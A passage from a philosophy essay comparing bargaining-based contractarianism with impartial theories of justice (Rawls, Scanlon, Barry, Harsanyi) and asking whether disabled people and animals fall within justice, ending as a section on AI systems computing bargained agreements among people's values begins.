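Only payoffs matter in bargaining theory, so two parties can also count as identically placed when their needs are very different. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 units of water during a drought. Ben needs it for the crops he lives on, and Ann wants it for an ornamental garden. If they have the same fallbacks and are willing to take the same gambles over the water, symmetry requires equal shares. Ben's need affects the result only if it changes his preferences about risk, and then Nash's rule may give him less.

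The economist John Roemer criticised this use of bargaining theory in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986). Scanlon writes in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986) that Roemer concluded that principles of justice must consider which goods people are dividing, as well as how much utility they get from them. The same objection applies to rights, such as Ben's claim to the water if it came from his own well.

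Roemer later showed that Nash's result depends heavily on leaving this information out. In *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory*, he restates the axioms for situations described by the actual alternatives and the parties' preferences over them. A rule may then treat two situations differently even if they offer the same utilities. Roemer finds that the restated axioms, including symmetry, hardly restrict what the rule can recommend. Nash gets a unique solution only because he also assumes that situations with the same utilities must have the same solution.

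Contractarians could reply that they leave this information out on purpose, since a self-interested Ann won't give up water just because Ben needs it more. But this defends the theory only as a prediction. Gauthier's proviso brings back some of the history by excluding gains from coercion. The proviso would not help Ben if neither of them owned the water and his only claim to a larger share was that he needed it in order to eat.

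Anyone who wants to count needs and resources still has to say which ones matter. Scanlon agrees with Roemer's criticism of bargaining theory but rejects his further argument that equality of resources, followed consistently, leads to equality of welfare. Roemer supports that argument with an example in which differences in endorphins affect how much utility two people, Andrea and Bob, get from corn. If endorphins count as a resource, it seems that anything else that affects a person's utility should too. Scanlon objects that one of Roemer's axioms requires the same division whenever the utilities match, even if the goods differ, and that only someone who already cared about utility alone would accept this axiom.

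Scanlon prefers to appeal to interests that people share despite their different tastes, such as food, shelter, education and the freedom to practise a religion. A fair society would protect everyone's religious freedom, but would not compensate a believer whose religion made her feel guilty, even though the guilt lowered her utility. She holds her beliefs because she thinks they are true, and would probably find it strange to be compensated for them. Scanlon accepts that people may disagree about which interests belong on the list. They would then have to explain why an interest matters, and he thinks a strong preference alone is a weak argument for including it.

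## How impartial contractualism removes bargaining power

Scanlon's list of interests does not include being able to do without other people. Impartial theorists think this ability should not affect what justice requires, and they design the agreement to exclude it. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) states that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". His footnote to the remark is about Braithwaite's two musicians.

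### The drummer and the violinist

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) had already tested Braithwaite's method by changing the instruments. Suppose Matthew plays jazz drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays at the same time, while Luke plays violin sonatas and needs quiet. Matthew already has everything he wants without a deal, so Luke has nothing to offer him. Rawls says that on Braithwaite's analysis it would be fair for Matthew to play as often as he likes, and he thought that something had obviously gone wrong.

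A ban on threats would not help Luke, because the drummer makes none and would play every evening even if Luke did not exist. So if Rawls is right about this case, the trouble lies partly in letting a good fallback count at all, even when nobody uses it as a threat. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, cites a passage from Rawls's last book that makes this explicit by listing wealth and native endowments alongside threat advantage as things that cannot be the basis of justice. On this view, Ann's 40 units should not affect the division just because she could keep them without a deal, even if they come from her own garden.

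Rawls's main argument starts from the purpose of principles of justice, which must rank people's conflicting claims. Trial by combat also ranks claims, because it produces a winner, but Rawls says people accept principles of justice to avoid settling matters by force and cunning. The ranking must therefore depend on features of people unrelated to their social position or their ability to intimidate others.

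Hobbes and Buchanan could accept this account of the purpose and still reject the conclusion. Buchanan's skilled thief gets terms that reflect what force would have achieved, without anyone using force. To rule out such terms, Rawls needs the further premise that strong and weak people have equal claims. He more or less admits this when he says that his conditions on principles have some moral force, and that only the reasonableness of the whole theory can justify them.

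### What a desperate worker accepts

Rawls mentions that the economist Amartya Sen had found a similar fault in Nash's rule. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen describes workers who agree to terrible wages because they might starve without a job. Even if Nash's rule predicts the wage correctly and both sides gain equally from the bargain, Sen denies that this makes the wage a good outcome, since we could still say that the employers exploited workers with poor bargaining power.

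Suppose Ann, an employer, could make 40 without her worker Ben, and together they produce 100. Nash's rule gives Ben a wage of 30. If the state starts paying the unemployed 20, Ben's fallback rises from 0 to 20 and his wage rises to 40, although he does the same work. Anyone who thinks both wages are fair has to accept that Ann could make a lower wage fair by getting the benefit abolished.

This doesn't prove that 30 is unfair. A contractarian can reply that Ann did not cause Ben's poverty and that he is better off for having met her. But Ben's consent can't settle whether 30 is fair, because he would have consented to 10 as well.

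Barry devotes a section of *Theories of Justice* to what is wrong with threat advantage. In the summary given by Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 128*, he argues that an agreement can be stable and benefit everyone and still be unjust, because the weaker side may accept it only for lack of a better option. If mutual benefit were the only test, the weak could never reject anything. As it stands, this is a better criticism of Hobbes than of Nash or Gauthier. Hobbes counted any freely accepted terms as just, whereas Nash's and Gauthier's rules would exclude a 95–5 split. But their rules measure Ben's gain relative to his fallback. If the injustice lies in how poor that fallback is, giving both parties equal gains will preserve it.

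Barry also thinks that justice should achieve something that self-interest would not achieve anyway. Cross takes this to be the key to Barry's theory. If "just" terms are those the strong and the weak would have settled on for their own benefit, it adds nothing to call them just. A contractarian could answer that working out those terms is useful, since people often fail to find them and fight instead. That is true, but it doesn't show that the terms are just, since an adviser who helped two gangs divide a city would be useful in the same way.

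### Choosing without knowing one's strength

Rawls removes bargaining power by removing the knowledge people would need to use it. Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties don't know their class, wealth, intelligence or strength. They also don't know what they want from life, how they feel about risk, or which generation they belong to. They do know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, and they assume that they will want more rather than less of what Rawls calls primary goods, which are things useful for almost any plan of life, such as liberties, opportunities and income.

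Rawls concludes that the parties have "no basis for bargaining in the usual sense". Ann can't hold out for principles that favour her because she doesn't know which ones do. People who wanted to form a bloc against the rest would have the same problem. The parties still have a disagreement point, which Rawls identifies with general egoism, where people pursue their own interests however they please. In the 100-unit case it is worth 40 to one party and nothing to the other, but neither knows who will get the 40.

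Hiding attitudes to risk also removes a source of bargaining power. Under Nash's rule, Ben's caution reduced his share even when both fallbacks were zero. Behind the veil, neither party knows how cautious it is, so Ben can't bargain more cautiously than the other party.

The veil of ignorance protects people only from advantages that the parties can't identify, and Rawls found one case where this isn't enough. The parties know that they all belong to the same generation, though not which one, so they could agree to save nothing for their successors, who are not there to object. To prevent this, Rawls assumes that the parties care about their descendants and requires them to choose a savings principle they would want earlier generations to have followed.

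Since the parties have the same information and reason in the same way, whatever persuades one persuades them all. Rawls says we can therefore treat the agreement as the choice of one person picked at random. This avoids the problem Thrasher raised for contractarians, who had to either justify symmetry or give up a unique answer. Rawls assumes symmetry from the start and says openly that he does so because the parties must be "treated equally as moral persons".

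He also thinks they would focus on the worst position they might end up in. With a fixed 100 units to divide, this leads to a 50–50 split. If they instead let each person keep their fallback and split the surplus, whoever turned out to be Ben would get only 30.

The veil alone doesn't rule out this second principle. It stops people from bargaining over principles, but they might still choose one that rewarded strength if they thought the gamble worth taking. Someone with an even chance of being Ann or Ben would get 50 units on average from a 70–30 split, the same as from an equal one.

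### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had used a similar device in 1953 and reached a different result. He imagined an impartial observer who has the same chance of being each member of society and who wants to do as well as possible. If there are n people, the observer's expected utility is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n,

so a rational observer chooses whatever gives people the highest average utility. Nobody's fallback appears in the formula. Ann could threaten to leave, but the observer would care only about how her leaving affected the average.

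If Ann and Ben both value the units linearly, every division of the 100 has the same average utility, and the observer has no reason to prefer 50–50 to 100–0. If they both value them by the square root, an equal split is best. But if Ben, perhaps because he is chronically ill, gets only half as much utility from any amount as Ann does, the observer gives Ann 80 units and Ben 20. This difference doesn't affect the division under Nash's rule. With the same square-root utilities and Ann's fallback of 40, Nash's rule gives Ben about 22, so he does slightly worse under an observer who takes no account of power than he would by bargaining with someone stronger.

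Otsuka uses a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel to explain the problem. A parent of two can move to the city, which would be better for the disabled child, or to the suburbs, which would be better for the healthy one. The numbers measure how well each child would do.

| | Healthy child | Disabled child | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Suburb | 25 | 6 | 15.5 |

Suppose the parent has only one child, who is equally likely to turn out healthy or disabled. Otsuka thinks the parent should choose the suburb, because it gives that child the better prospects. But if there are two children, the disabled one can object to having 6 instead of 10 so that a sibling who is already better off can have 25 instead of 20. The equal-chance observer treats two people as if they were two possible futures of one person, which removes their bargaining power but also the disabled child's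 ground for complaint.

### Reasons for refusing

Under Scanlon's test, a principle fails if someone could reasonably reject it. On one version of the test, which Scanlon calls the complaint model, a person's objection must concern what the principle does to her. She can reasonably reject the principle if there is an alternative to which nobody else has an equally strong objection. We therefore compare individuals' objections one pair at a time instead of adding them up.

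Suppose Ann proposes 70–30 and Ben proposes 50–50. Each would lose 20 units under the other's proposal. Ben's objection is stronger, because he would have less than Ann even before the loss. Ann could leave and keep her 40 if Ben refuses, but that gives him no reason to think that she should have more.

She may have other reasons for wanting more, some of which might be good. If she spent a year growing the 40 units, she can object to a principle that makes her work for nothing. This objection doesn't depend on her bargaining power. If the harvest were already in a common store and she couldn't take it back, she would have no fallback, but she could still object because she did the work. If she could get the 40 units only by robbing Ben, she would have a fallback but couldn't make this objection.

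Barry preferred Scanlon's test to Rawls's veil because he thought that people who don't know their own interests can't really agree to anything. He asked which principles nobody could reasonably reject as "the basis for informed, unforced general agreement", a phrase quoted in Times Higher Education's *Liberty, neutrality, equity* (1997). The agreement must be informed, which rules out the veil, and unforced, which rules out threats. Requiring agreement also protects minorities because, as Cross explains, it rules out a system that benefits 95% of people at the unfair expense of the other 5%.

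Critics have doubted that the test settles much. Cross reports Richard Arneson's complaint that it requires only that we follow the rules with the best moral reasons behind them, and Albert Weale's description of Barry's contract as an "unnecessary theoretical epicycle". Barry largely accepted Weale's point. He regarded the contract as a way of organising arguments that we could make without it, and said that the parties share a standard of reasonableness because the theory gives them one. Much therefore depends on his premise that people are moral equals. This premise rules out "I am stronger" as a reason, but Ann and Ben can still disagree about how much a year's gardening is worth, whereas bargaining theory would have given them a figure.

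### Equal division as a benchmark

As Otsuka explains, Rawls still understood fair cooperation as a kind of reciprocity, in which everyone benefits compared with a suitable benchmark. Rawls measured these benefits from an equal division, because measuring them from the way things are now would let people who already owned a lot keep the advantages they had acquired through luck or past injustice.

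This benchmark is a starting point, like a disagreement point, but it is not a prediction of what will happen if the talks fail. Ann has to justify anything she gets above an equal share, whereas Nash's rule started her at 40. Because the total is fixed at 100 units, nobody can get more than 50 without leaving someone else with less, so each gets 50.

Impartial contractualism does less to determine how income should be divided when the total can grow. Suppose that strict equality would leave Ann and Ben with only 35 each, because Ann would have little reason to develop her talents, and that lower taxes would encourage her to produce more. The other figures below come from one of Otsuka's examples, with each unit representing $1,000 of income.

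| Arrangement | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Difference principle | 75 | 50 | 62.5 |
| Highest average | 100 | 40 | 70 |

The difference principle is Rawls's rule that inequalities of income and wealth should benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. He argued that Ann and Ben, starting from equality, would gain together until Ann had 75 and Ben had 50, and would then stop because any further gain for Ann would leave Ben with less. Otsuka replies that this depends on the order in which we consider the options. If we compare equality with 100–40 first, both gain from that too, and a move to 75–50 would then leave Ann with less. Each distribution corresponds to a level of taxation, and Rawls gives no reason to consider high taxes before low ones.

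So the benchmark rules out an appeal to Ann's fallback, but it leaves open how to divide the gains from cooperation. Robert Nozick made a related objection in 1974. He imagined the less talented offering to cooperate only if they got as much as possible, and asked why their demand was any more reasonable than the same demand from the talented.

Otsuka thinks the veil doesn't help Rawls here either. In his view, Rawls has no good reason to stop the parties from assuming they are equally likely to be anyone, and on that assumption they would choose 100–40, provided 40 is enough to live on decently. Otsuka instead defends the difference principle with Scanlon's kind of comparison. Ben can ask why he should drop from 50 to 40 so that Ann, who would be ahead anyway, gets even further ahead. Ann can reply that she would lose 25 and he would lose only 10, and Otsuka agrees that the size of her loss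 matters. He thinks the balance of complaints favours Ben in cases like this one, but might not if Ann had much more to gain and Ben very little to lose. The difference principle then holds only under certain economic conditions and isn't basic to justice.

He also shows that Ann's strength may depend on choices that society has yet to make. A country might be able to build its economy around either computing or manufacturing. People who are good at mathematics would earn more if it chose computing, and people who are good with their hands would earn more if it chose manufacturing. Neither group has a natural claim to be better off. If the country chooses computing, it owes an explanation to the people who are good with their hands, because they would have been the better-off group under an equally productive alternative.

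### Why would the strong comply?

None of these devices removes anyone's actual strength. When the veil lifts, Ann still has her 40 units, and now she knows it. De Jasay (1996) objects on behalf of people like her. On his reading, Rawls's fairness first leads everyone to ignore their initial advantages, and the difference principle is only what prudent people would then choose. Ann may well ask why she should ignore her advantages in the first place.

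With a fallback of 40, she still gains from an equal split, though she may be tempted to hold out for 70. If her fallback is 60, she loses whenever she complies. She never made the agreement behind the veil, so refusing it now breaks no promise. Telling her that refusal would be unjust doesn't answer her question, which is why she should care about justice on these terms. If enough people are in her position, the rules may collapse, or survive only through force that the strong may control.

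Barry thought it absurd to demand that a theory of justice "pick people up by the scruff of the neck" and make them behave. His theory relies on a desire that he thought most people have, to live in a society whose members all freely accept its main rules. Someone with this desire won't want terms that others accept only because they are desperate. If Ann has this desire, she has a reason to take 50 even when she could keep 60, because she wants to be able to justify her share to Ben.

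This assumes quite a lot about Ann. Diemut Bubeck objected that the theory works only if people are already in the habit of restraining themselves and justifying what they do. Matt Matravers argued that it needs a strong commitment to human equality, and Barry accepted that he was showing what follows for people who have one. So Barry can answer someone who believes that Ben is her equal and hasn't thought through what this means for their division, but he has no answer for someone who doesn't believe it.

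Rawls gives the parties a sense of justice, meaning they can understand and act on whatever principles they agree to, and know this about one another. It doesn't influence their choice, which remains self-interested. But he requires them to consider whether real people could live by the principles, and not to make agreements they could keep only with great difficulty. He expects people who grow up under just institutions to develop a desire to support them. If a conception of justice would not produce that desire, the parties have a reason to choose another.

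The parties could reject equal terms on the ground that strong people would find them unbearable, which might seem to bring bargaining power back in. Rawls can answer that finding terms hard to live with is different from being able to get better ones. A slave might find his terms unbearable but be unable to change them, while Ann could live comfortably on 50 and still be able to take 60. Only the difficulty of living with the terms should count. But whether strong people would come to accept equal terms is a psychological question, which Rawls can't settle by describing the parties.

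In 1958 Rawls had also appealed to a duty of fair play. People who knowingly accept the benefits of a practice they regard as fair owe it to the others to do their part, even when they would gain by cheating. He compared tax-dodgers to workers who enjoy higher wages won by a union but won't pay its dues. This argument works well when Ann's fallback is 40, because she gains from cooperating and would be cheating Ben if she broke the rules. When her fallback is 60, she can decline to take part. Rawls says that someone who rejects a practice should announce it in advance and avoid its benefits. A self-sufficient Ann could do that, so the duty of fair play doesn't require her to join.

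Contractarians also have trouble explaining why people would comply. Barry, like Hampton, thought that self-interest would tempt people to break a mutual-advantage agreement. He also rejected the hybrid view, justice as reciprocity, because a person who wants to act fairly has no reason to support terms that merely reflect power, which can be plainly unfair. Jonathan Wolff replied that some cheating is no threat to a society unless it spreads, and that whether it spreads depends on the facts. His reply helps Barry as much as Gauthier, because an impartial society can also survive some people who feel no loyalty to its rules, as long as enough others do.

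Mutual-advantage theories still rely less on loyalty than impartial ones, because their terms give everyone something to lose if cooperation ends. Under impartial terms, the strong may have nothing to lose by ending cooperation, and their compliance then depends on whether they care about justice or others can restrain them.

### Rough equality of power

Weale, who had called Barry's contract an epicycle, proposed his own theory in *Democratic Justice and the Social Contract* (2013). He keeps the idea that people agree for mutual advantage, but requires that they deliberate together and have roughly equal bargaining power. He thinks self-interested people can reach just terms if nobody can dominate.

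Suppose Ann and Ben can share 100 units if they make a deal, and would each keep 20 without one. Splitting the surplus of 60 equally gives them 50 each, which is also what an impartial theorist would recommend for dividing a fixed 100. Neither does worse than their fallback, and neither can force better terms on the other, so the motivation objection largely disappears. The parties in Rawls's 1958 paper were in much the same position. He assumed they were equal enough in power that none could dominate, and he had them commit to principles before they knew which future disputes those principles would decide.

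Critics of Weale have argued that mutual advantage and impartiality can't be combined. The problem arises when the balance of power changes. Suppose Ann's fallback rises to 40 and Ben's falls to zero. If Weale lets the terms change with the balance of power, they become 70–30, and the earlier equality was just luck. If he says that society should restore the balance first, Ann loses 20 units, so he can't justify this to her as being to her advantage. He would have to say that nobody should be able to dominate anyone else, which is an impartial reason.

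A society can use both ideals, though the critics are right that one has to take priority when they conflict. It could limit inequalities of power for impartial reasons, then let people bargain for their own benefit within those limits. Labour law does something like this when it protects unions and leaves them to negotiate wages. Such a society needs less day-to-day goodwill than one that asks the strong to disregard their advantages in every dealing, but it still needs enough people to support the limits, including some who would do better without them.

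The limits would have to cover wealth as well as fallbacks and votes. Under Nash's rule, Ann's savings alone got her about 66 of the 100 units. Equal power may therefore require nearly equal wealth, which would be hard to maintain if workers kept the full fruits of their labour, as Weale thinks they should, because some people produce much more than others.

Even bargainers with equal power might not reach impartial terms. In the earlier drought example, they would split the water evenly, but Scanlon would let Ben object that he needs more than half for his crops.

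## People and animals with nothing to bargain with

So far Ben has always had something Ann wanted, even if it was only his help in producing the 100 units. In *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), Hume considers rational creatures in a much worse position. They live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, whatever we did to them. Hume thinks the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would not, "properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice" towards them. They could own nothing, and only our kindness would limit what we took from them.

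Hume reaches this conclusion because he thinks justice exists only where it is useful. Rules of property would be pointless if everything were as plentiful as air, or if people cared about one another's interests as much as their own. They lapse after a shipwreck, when following them would only get people killed. They would also be useless among very unequal creatures, he says, because the stronger side could take whatever it liked without inconvenience. But the rules would be useful to the weaker side. Hume's conclusion follows only if the rules must also be useful to those strong enough to ignore them.

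Hume says this is plainly our situation with animals, but he is more guarded about people. He writes that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" that Indians were in the same position as animals, and that Europeans abandoned both justice and humanity in how they treated them. He says men in many countries have reduced women to something like slavery, but he thinks women can usually break up the men's alliance and share in their rights. Neither example shows that justice would protect a group that really is powerless.

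### The argument from contribution

Hume's creatures fall outside justice because they cannot resist. Critics of contractarianism usually put the problem in terms of what people can contribute:

1. Justice covers only those whose cooperation benefits others.
2. Some people and all animals cannot offer this.
3. Therefore, nobody owes them anything as a matter of justice.

For a contractarian, the first premise follows directly from bargaining theory. If Ann can produce 100 units alone and Ben can add nothing, cooperation creates no surplus, and anything Ben gets leaves Ann below her fallback. He might still get something if he could disrupt her work, but a severely disabled person usually can't do that either.

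The second premise needs some care, because a horse can do a great deal of useful work. But its owner gets that work without the horse's agreement, just as Hume's masters would get "servile obedience" from the weaker creatures. Being useful therefore gives you bargaining power only if others gain more by coming to terms with you than by simply using you.

Hume softens the conclusion by adding a duty of humanity. Gauthier can't do the same, at least for people who feel no compassion, because he derives moral constraints from rational agreement alone.

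### Big burns Little

Usefulness doesn't guarantee much, as we can see by giving Big and Little new options. Each man can make one happy day for himself or give two happy days to the other. If they both give, they each get two. But Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive, and if he cares only about himself, he has no reason not to. At best, Little could give Big two days while Big makes one for himself. That also gives Big three, so no agreement would leave him better off than burning Little.

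Little does have something to contribute here, since with his help Big can get twice what he would make alone. But Big gains even more by burning him. The less Little can offer, the less Big needs to gain from burning him to prefer doing so. If Little's cooperation were worth only 1.1 happy days to Big, a gain of 1.2 from burning him would be enough.

Gauthier's proviso against gaining at another's expense does not rule out burning for Big. The proviso applies to people who want to cooperate, and Gauthier's reason for accepting it is that others will refuse to deal with anyone who rejects it. If Little refused, Big would lose an agreement worth two happy days, which he is already willing to give up for the three he gets from burning. If the proviso did stop Big from counting those three days, his fallback would be one, and both men would gain from cooperating.

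Other people might shun Big for what he did. If they don't care about Little, their only reason to do so is the fear that Big will burn them next, and anyone he needs can be fairly sure he won't.

The example is far-fetched, but a farmer faces similar payoffs when a pig is worth more to him as meat than it could ever be alive. The pig's ability to suffer makes no difference to the bargain. By the same reasoning, a machine that felt nothing would be entitled to fair terms if it were useful enough and could refuse to cooperate. Little's standing would also depend on whom he dealt with, since someone who gained less from burning him would have a reason to cooperate with him. People could be in his position if they had to deal with a much stronger AI, a case discussed in a later section.

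### Insurance against disability

Contractarians may exclude fewer people than this suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Becker (2005) argues in *Reciprocity, Justice, and Disability* that self-interested parties would include most disabled people and everyone who cares for them. Many disabled people already contribute, and others could with some rehabilitation or changes to their workplace. Society can gain by paying for these, but only if they cost less than the person will later contribute.

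Becker proposes social insurance for people who will never be able to contribute. Anyone might become severely disabled, so everyone has a reason to join a scheme that guarantees decent care to whoever needs it.

This works well for people who are healthy when they join. Suppose a community has 98 healthy people, each with a 2% chance of needing care that costs 100 units, and two people who already need it and can't pay. The healthy people could insure themselves for 2 units each. Covering the other two would raise the price to about 4 units each. The healthy people might gladly pay that if they couldn't get insurance otherwise, but they can get it for half the price by leaving the two out.

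Contractarian parties know their own condition, so it is hard to see why the healthy would agree to equal premiums. If nobody knew their own condition, everyone could agree to them. An impartial theorist could say that nobody could reasonably reject equal premiums, but she would then have to explain why the same argument doesn't require compensation for every other kind of bad luck.

People may also want to insure those they love. Silvers and Francis (2005) report in *Justice through Trust* that Becker and the philosopher Andrews Reath both expect self-interested bargainers to do this. Parents who don't yet know whether their child will be disabled have a reason to want this insurance, which would protect some people who are disabled from birth. But a child whose parents didn't care enough to join the scheme would have no claim, and people have no need to insure themselves against becoming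 an animal.

### Trust as a contribution

Silvers and Francis think the mistake is to picture the social contract as a bargain. They point out that the legal idea that each party to a contract must receive something in return took hold only in the nineteenth century. They suggest that people can also reach agreement by coming to trust one another. Following the philosopher Annette Baier, they define trust as accepting that someone has power over something you care about, while being confident that she won't use it to do harm.

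People who could never negotiate can still trust others. Silvers and Francis mention Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay, who has severe cognitive disabilities but clearly trusts people and withdraws her trust when they don't deserve it. The only people they consider incapable of trust are those in very deep comas or persistent vegetative states.

Trust counts as a contribution because cooperation takes less effort when people don't have to police each other. If a society keeps its commitments to its weakest members, who can neither reward nor punish it, others can be more confident that it will keep its commitments to them. Silvers and Francis recall Hume's farmer, who won't help with his neighbour's harvest because he would then have to depend on the neighbour when his own corn ripened. He might take the risk if he had seen the neighbour keep a commitment to someone weaker.

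This gives self-interested people a reason to treat the powerless well, but probably not a strong enough one. People can often distinguish someone who cheats everyone from someone who cheats only those who can't retaliate. Slaveholders, for example, could trust one another in trade. Silvers and Francis cite research in which people contributed to public goods when they saw others cooperating, but this is weak evidence of how people react when others neglect someone who has nothing to contribute. Little could also trust Big completely without giving him any reason to put down the matches.

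Silvers and Francis could reply that their contractors differ from Big because their theory lets the parties care about one another. That makes the theory more attractive, but the protection then comes largely from this concern for others, which the exclusion argument did not assume. In *The Capacity to Trust as a Contractual Basis for Robust Moral Status*, a chapter of his book *The Disabled Contract*, Jonas-Sébastien Beaudry considers theirs the best contractarian argument for including people with severe intellectual disabilities. But he concludes in *Beyond Contractual Relations* that some of these people cannot fit within a contract.

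Silvers and Francis think we also owe trustworthiness to animals we have placed in a position to trust us, and that eating a pet would be the clearest injustice. On their view, people had no such obligations before they domesticated animals. Whether eating farm animals is unjust depends partly on whether killing them for food weakens people's trust in one another, which is disputed. It seems strange for a pig's claim to depend on trust, since a wild deer that has never trusted anyone can suffer as much as a tame one.

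### Standing through someone else's contract

Andrew Cohen suggests that people who can bargain could secure moral standing for those who can't. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob will make a contract with Jane only if she accepts duties to his dog, Rosko. If she agrees and then harms Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob.

Rosko's standing still depends on Bob, because the next contract might leave the dog out if Bob stopped caring about him. Julia Tanner objects that contractors might protect only certain kinds of animals, and only when this didn't conflict with the contractors' own interests. Such protection would make the dog's status "merely derivative or contingent", a phrase Beaudry uses about disabled people in *Disability and Contractual Expectations*.

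It may also require Bob to give up a lot. Suppose he and Jane have 100 units to divide and both get nothing without a deal. Protecting Rosko would use up 5 units, and Bob values that protection the same as 20 units for himself. If Rosko has no protection unless they agree, Nash's rule gives Bob 37.5 units and Jane 57.5. Without the dog they would have had 50 each, so Bob's affection for Rosko gives Jane 7.5 more units and leaves Bob with 12.5 fewer, which is more than the 5 units the protection uses.

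The same could happen to the mother of a disabled child. Kittay argues that contractarian theories tend to underestimate the needs of both carers and the people they care for. Many contractarians, including Gauthier, leave concern for others out of the bargain. Susan Dimock points out that including it would let others exploit the people who feel it, especially women, who in most cultures are raised to put other people's welfare first. But contractarians who exclude this concern also lose Cohen's way of protecting Rosko.

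### A convention of helping

Peter Vanderschraaf defends justice as mutual advantage but agrees with its critics that the vulnerable must share in the benefits. According to Sugden's *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection* (2021), Vanderschraaf thinks that many existing theories, including Hume's, fail this test and so are not proper accounts of justice. Eriksson's *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022) describes Vanderschraaf's own theory, in which justice consists of conventions that rational, self-interested people would choose for dealing with partly conflicting interests. Vanderschraaf tries to show that such conventions can benefit people who contribute nothing.

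In a simplified version of his model of giving aid, a helper gives up 1 unit and the person helped gains 5. For every time an able person needs help, two people ask her for it, one who can return the favour and one who never can. Everyone follows the rule of helping anyone in need who has not wrongly refused to help others. Each round, an able person therefore gains 5 units and gives up 2, a net gain of 3. Turning away the vulnerable person would save her 1 unit, but others would then refuse to help her when she needs it. If she expects to need help often enough, she does better by keeping to the rule.

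So self-interested people can sustain a practice that protects people who can neither contribute nor retaliate. But they could also sustain one that let them turn the vulnerable away without penalty, and each able person would then gain 4 units instead of 3. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the objection that mutual advantage can never protect the vulnerable from the objection that whether it does so is merely contingent. An example like Vanderschraaf's answers the first objection but not the second.

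The inclusive convention would also break down if too many people needed help. If each able person got six requests for every time she needed help herself, she would do better on her own. This simple model also doesn't determine who counts as someone in need, so a community could extend the rule to cows or leave out a minority it despised.

As a contractarian might point out, people's safety always depends on what others are willing to do, whichever theory is true. But the theories still differ about a society that lets its disabled members starve. An impartial theorist can call this unjust even if everyone with any power accepts it. If justice consists only of the conventions people have settled on, and those conventions exclude disabled people, nobody has broken a rule of justice.

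### Rawls's contributors

Impartial theorists don't necessarily include everyone either. Rawls describes society as a system of cooperation among "normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life", as Silvers and Francis quote him. He assumes at first that everyone has enough intellectual ability to play a normal part and that nobody has unusually expensive medical needs. Each party behind the veil of ignorance therefore knows that she is a contributor, but not which one. Rawls faced much the same problem with later generations.

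Ronald Dworkin objected that the difference principle is not sensitive enough to disability because it defines the worst-off group in economic terms. Someone who needs a wheelchair and a specially equipped van to get to work may have an average income and still be much worse off than her colleagues. Cynthia Stark replied that Rawls never meant the principle to cover disabilities that prevent people from cooperating fully. She may well be right about what he meant, but another principle is then needed to cover people with such disabilities.

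Martha Nussbaum traces the problem to confusing who chooses the principles with whom they are for. If the principles are only for the contractors who choose them, people who can't take part in the choice aren't protected either. She also objects to making mutual benefit the reason for cooperating, since some people will depend on others all their lives.

Part of Nussbaum's explanation is that disabled people were not included in society when philosophers developed social contract theory in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Silvers and Francis doubt this. Samuel Johnson was blind in one eye and deaf in one ear, and sometimes seems to have been too depressed to get out of bed, yet his contemporaries saw him as a brilliant man with some oddities. Nussbaum's distinction between the two questions would stand even if Silvers and Francis are right about the history.

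In her own view, a just society must bring everyone, including people who could never be parties to a contract, as far as possible up to a minimum level of certain central capabilities. She therefore rejects the first premise of the exclusion argument. Silvers and Francis worry that a standard based on what is normal for the species would stigmatise people who can't reach it and encourage pressure on others to accept risky treatment. The capabilities view also leaves Ann's question about compliance unanswered, since Ann may have to pay for a scheme that will never benefit her.

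One could instead keep Rawls's method and hide from the parties whether they will be able to contribute. They would then have a good reason to accept the equal premiums that Becker's healthy contractors might refuse. It is less clear whether the veil should also hide their species. Someone who might turn out to be a hen would choose very different rules for farming. The parties can't settle this themselves, because we have to decide who they might turn out to be before they can choose.

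### Who gets a trustee?

Scanlon's test does not depend on what anyone contributes. Little can object to a principle that lets Big burn him, and his objection is far stronger than Big's objection to missing a happy day. If Little couldn't speak or reason, a trustee could object for him.

Nussbaum rejects trustees as a solution for social contract theory because they would also be parties to the contract, with their own interests to protect. Silvers and Francis agree that this is a serious problem. Unless we can independently know what a person needs, we can't tell whether their trustee has betrayed them.

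This danger is greatest in a bargain, where a trustee for someone with nothing to offer would have to ask the other parties, herself included, for a sacrifice. It matters less under Scanlon's test, because others can examine the reasons she gives. She could still misunderstand the person she speaks for. Silvers and Francis also fear that trustees would replace people who can speak for themselves, just because those people speak awkwardly and others find it uncomfortable.

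A trustee could speak for anything, even a tree. Silvers and Francis leave open whether animals or other entities should have trustees, and Scanlon needs some reason to give one to a hen but not to an oak. The obvious reason is that a hen can suffer, but he can't get this reason from his test, because we can't compare objections until we know whose objections count.

He could also leave animals outside the contract and say that it covers only part of morality, so torturing a deer is wrong for some other reason. This is closer to Hume's duty of humanity, except that the reason need not depend on anyone feeling compassion. Gauthier cannot take this approach because he has no other part of morality to appeal to.

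A hen that spends its life in a small cage has a much stronger complaint than a shopper who would have to pay a little more for eggs, but the hen's complaint counts in Scanlon's test only if hens have claims of their own.

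## Combining many people's values by bargaining

A trustee has to work out what someone else would agree to, and several researchers want AI systems to do this for many people at once. The system would compute the agreement that those people, or better-informed versions of them, would reach with one another, and then act on it. This is attractive partly because the designers don't have to decide whose moral views are correct. Adding up everyone's preferences would also avoid that decision, but it lets large gains for some people outweigh serious losses that others would never have agreed to.

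As in any other bargaining problem, someone computing an agreement has to decide who the parties are, what each gets if they disagree, and how much each counts. Power can therefore affect the result even if the parties never meet and the AI has no interests of its own.

### Four ways to compute an agreement

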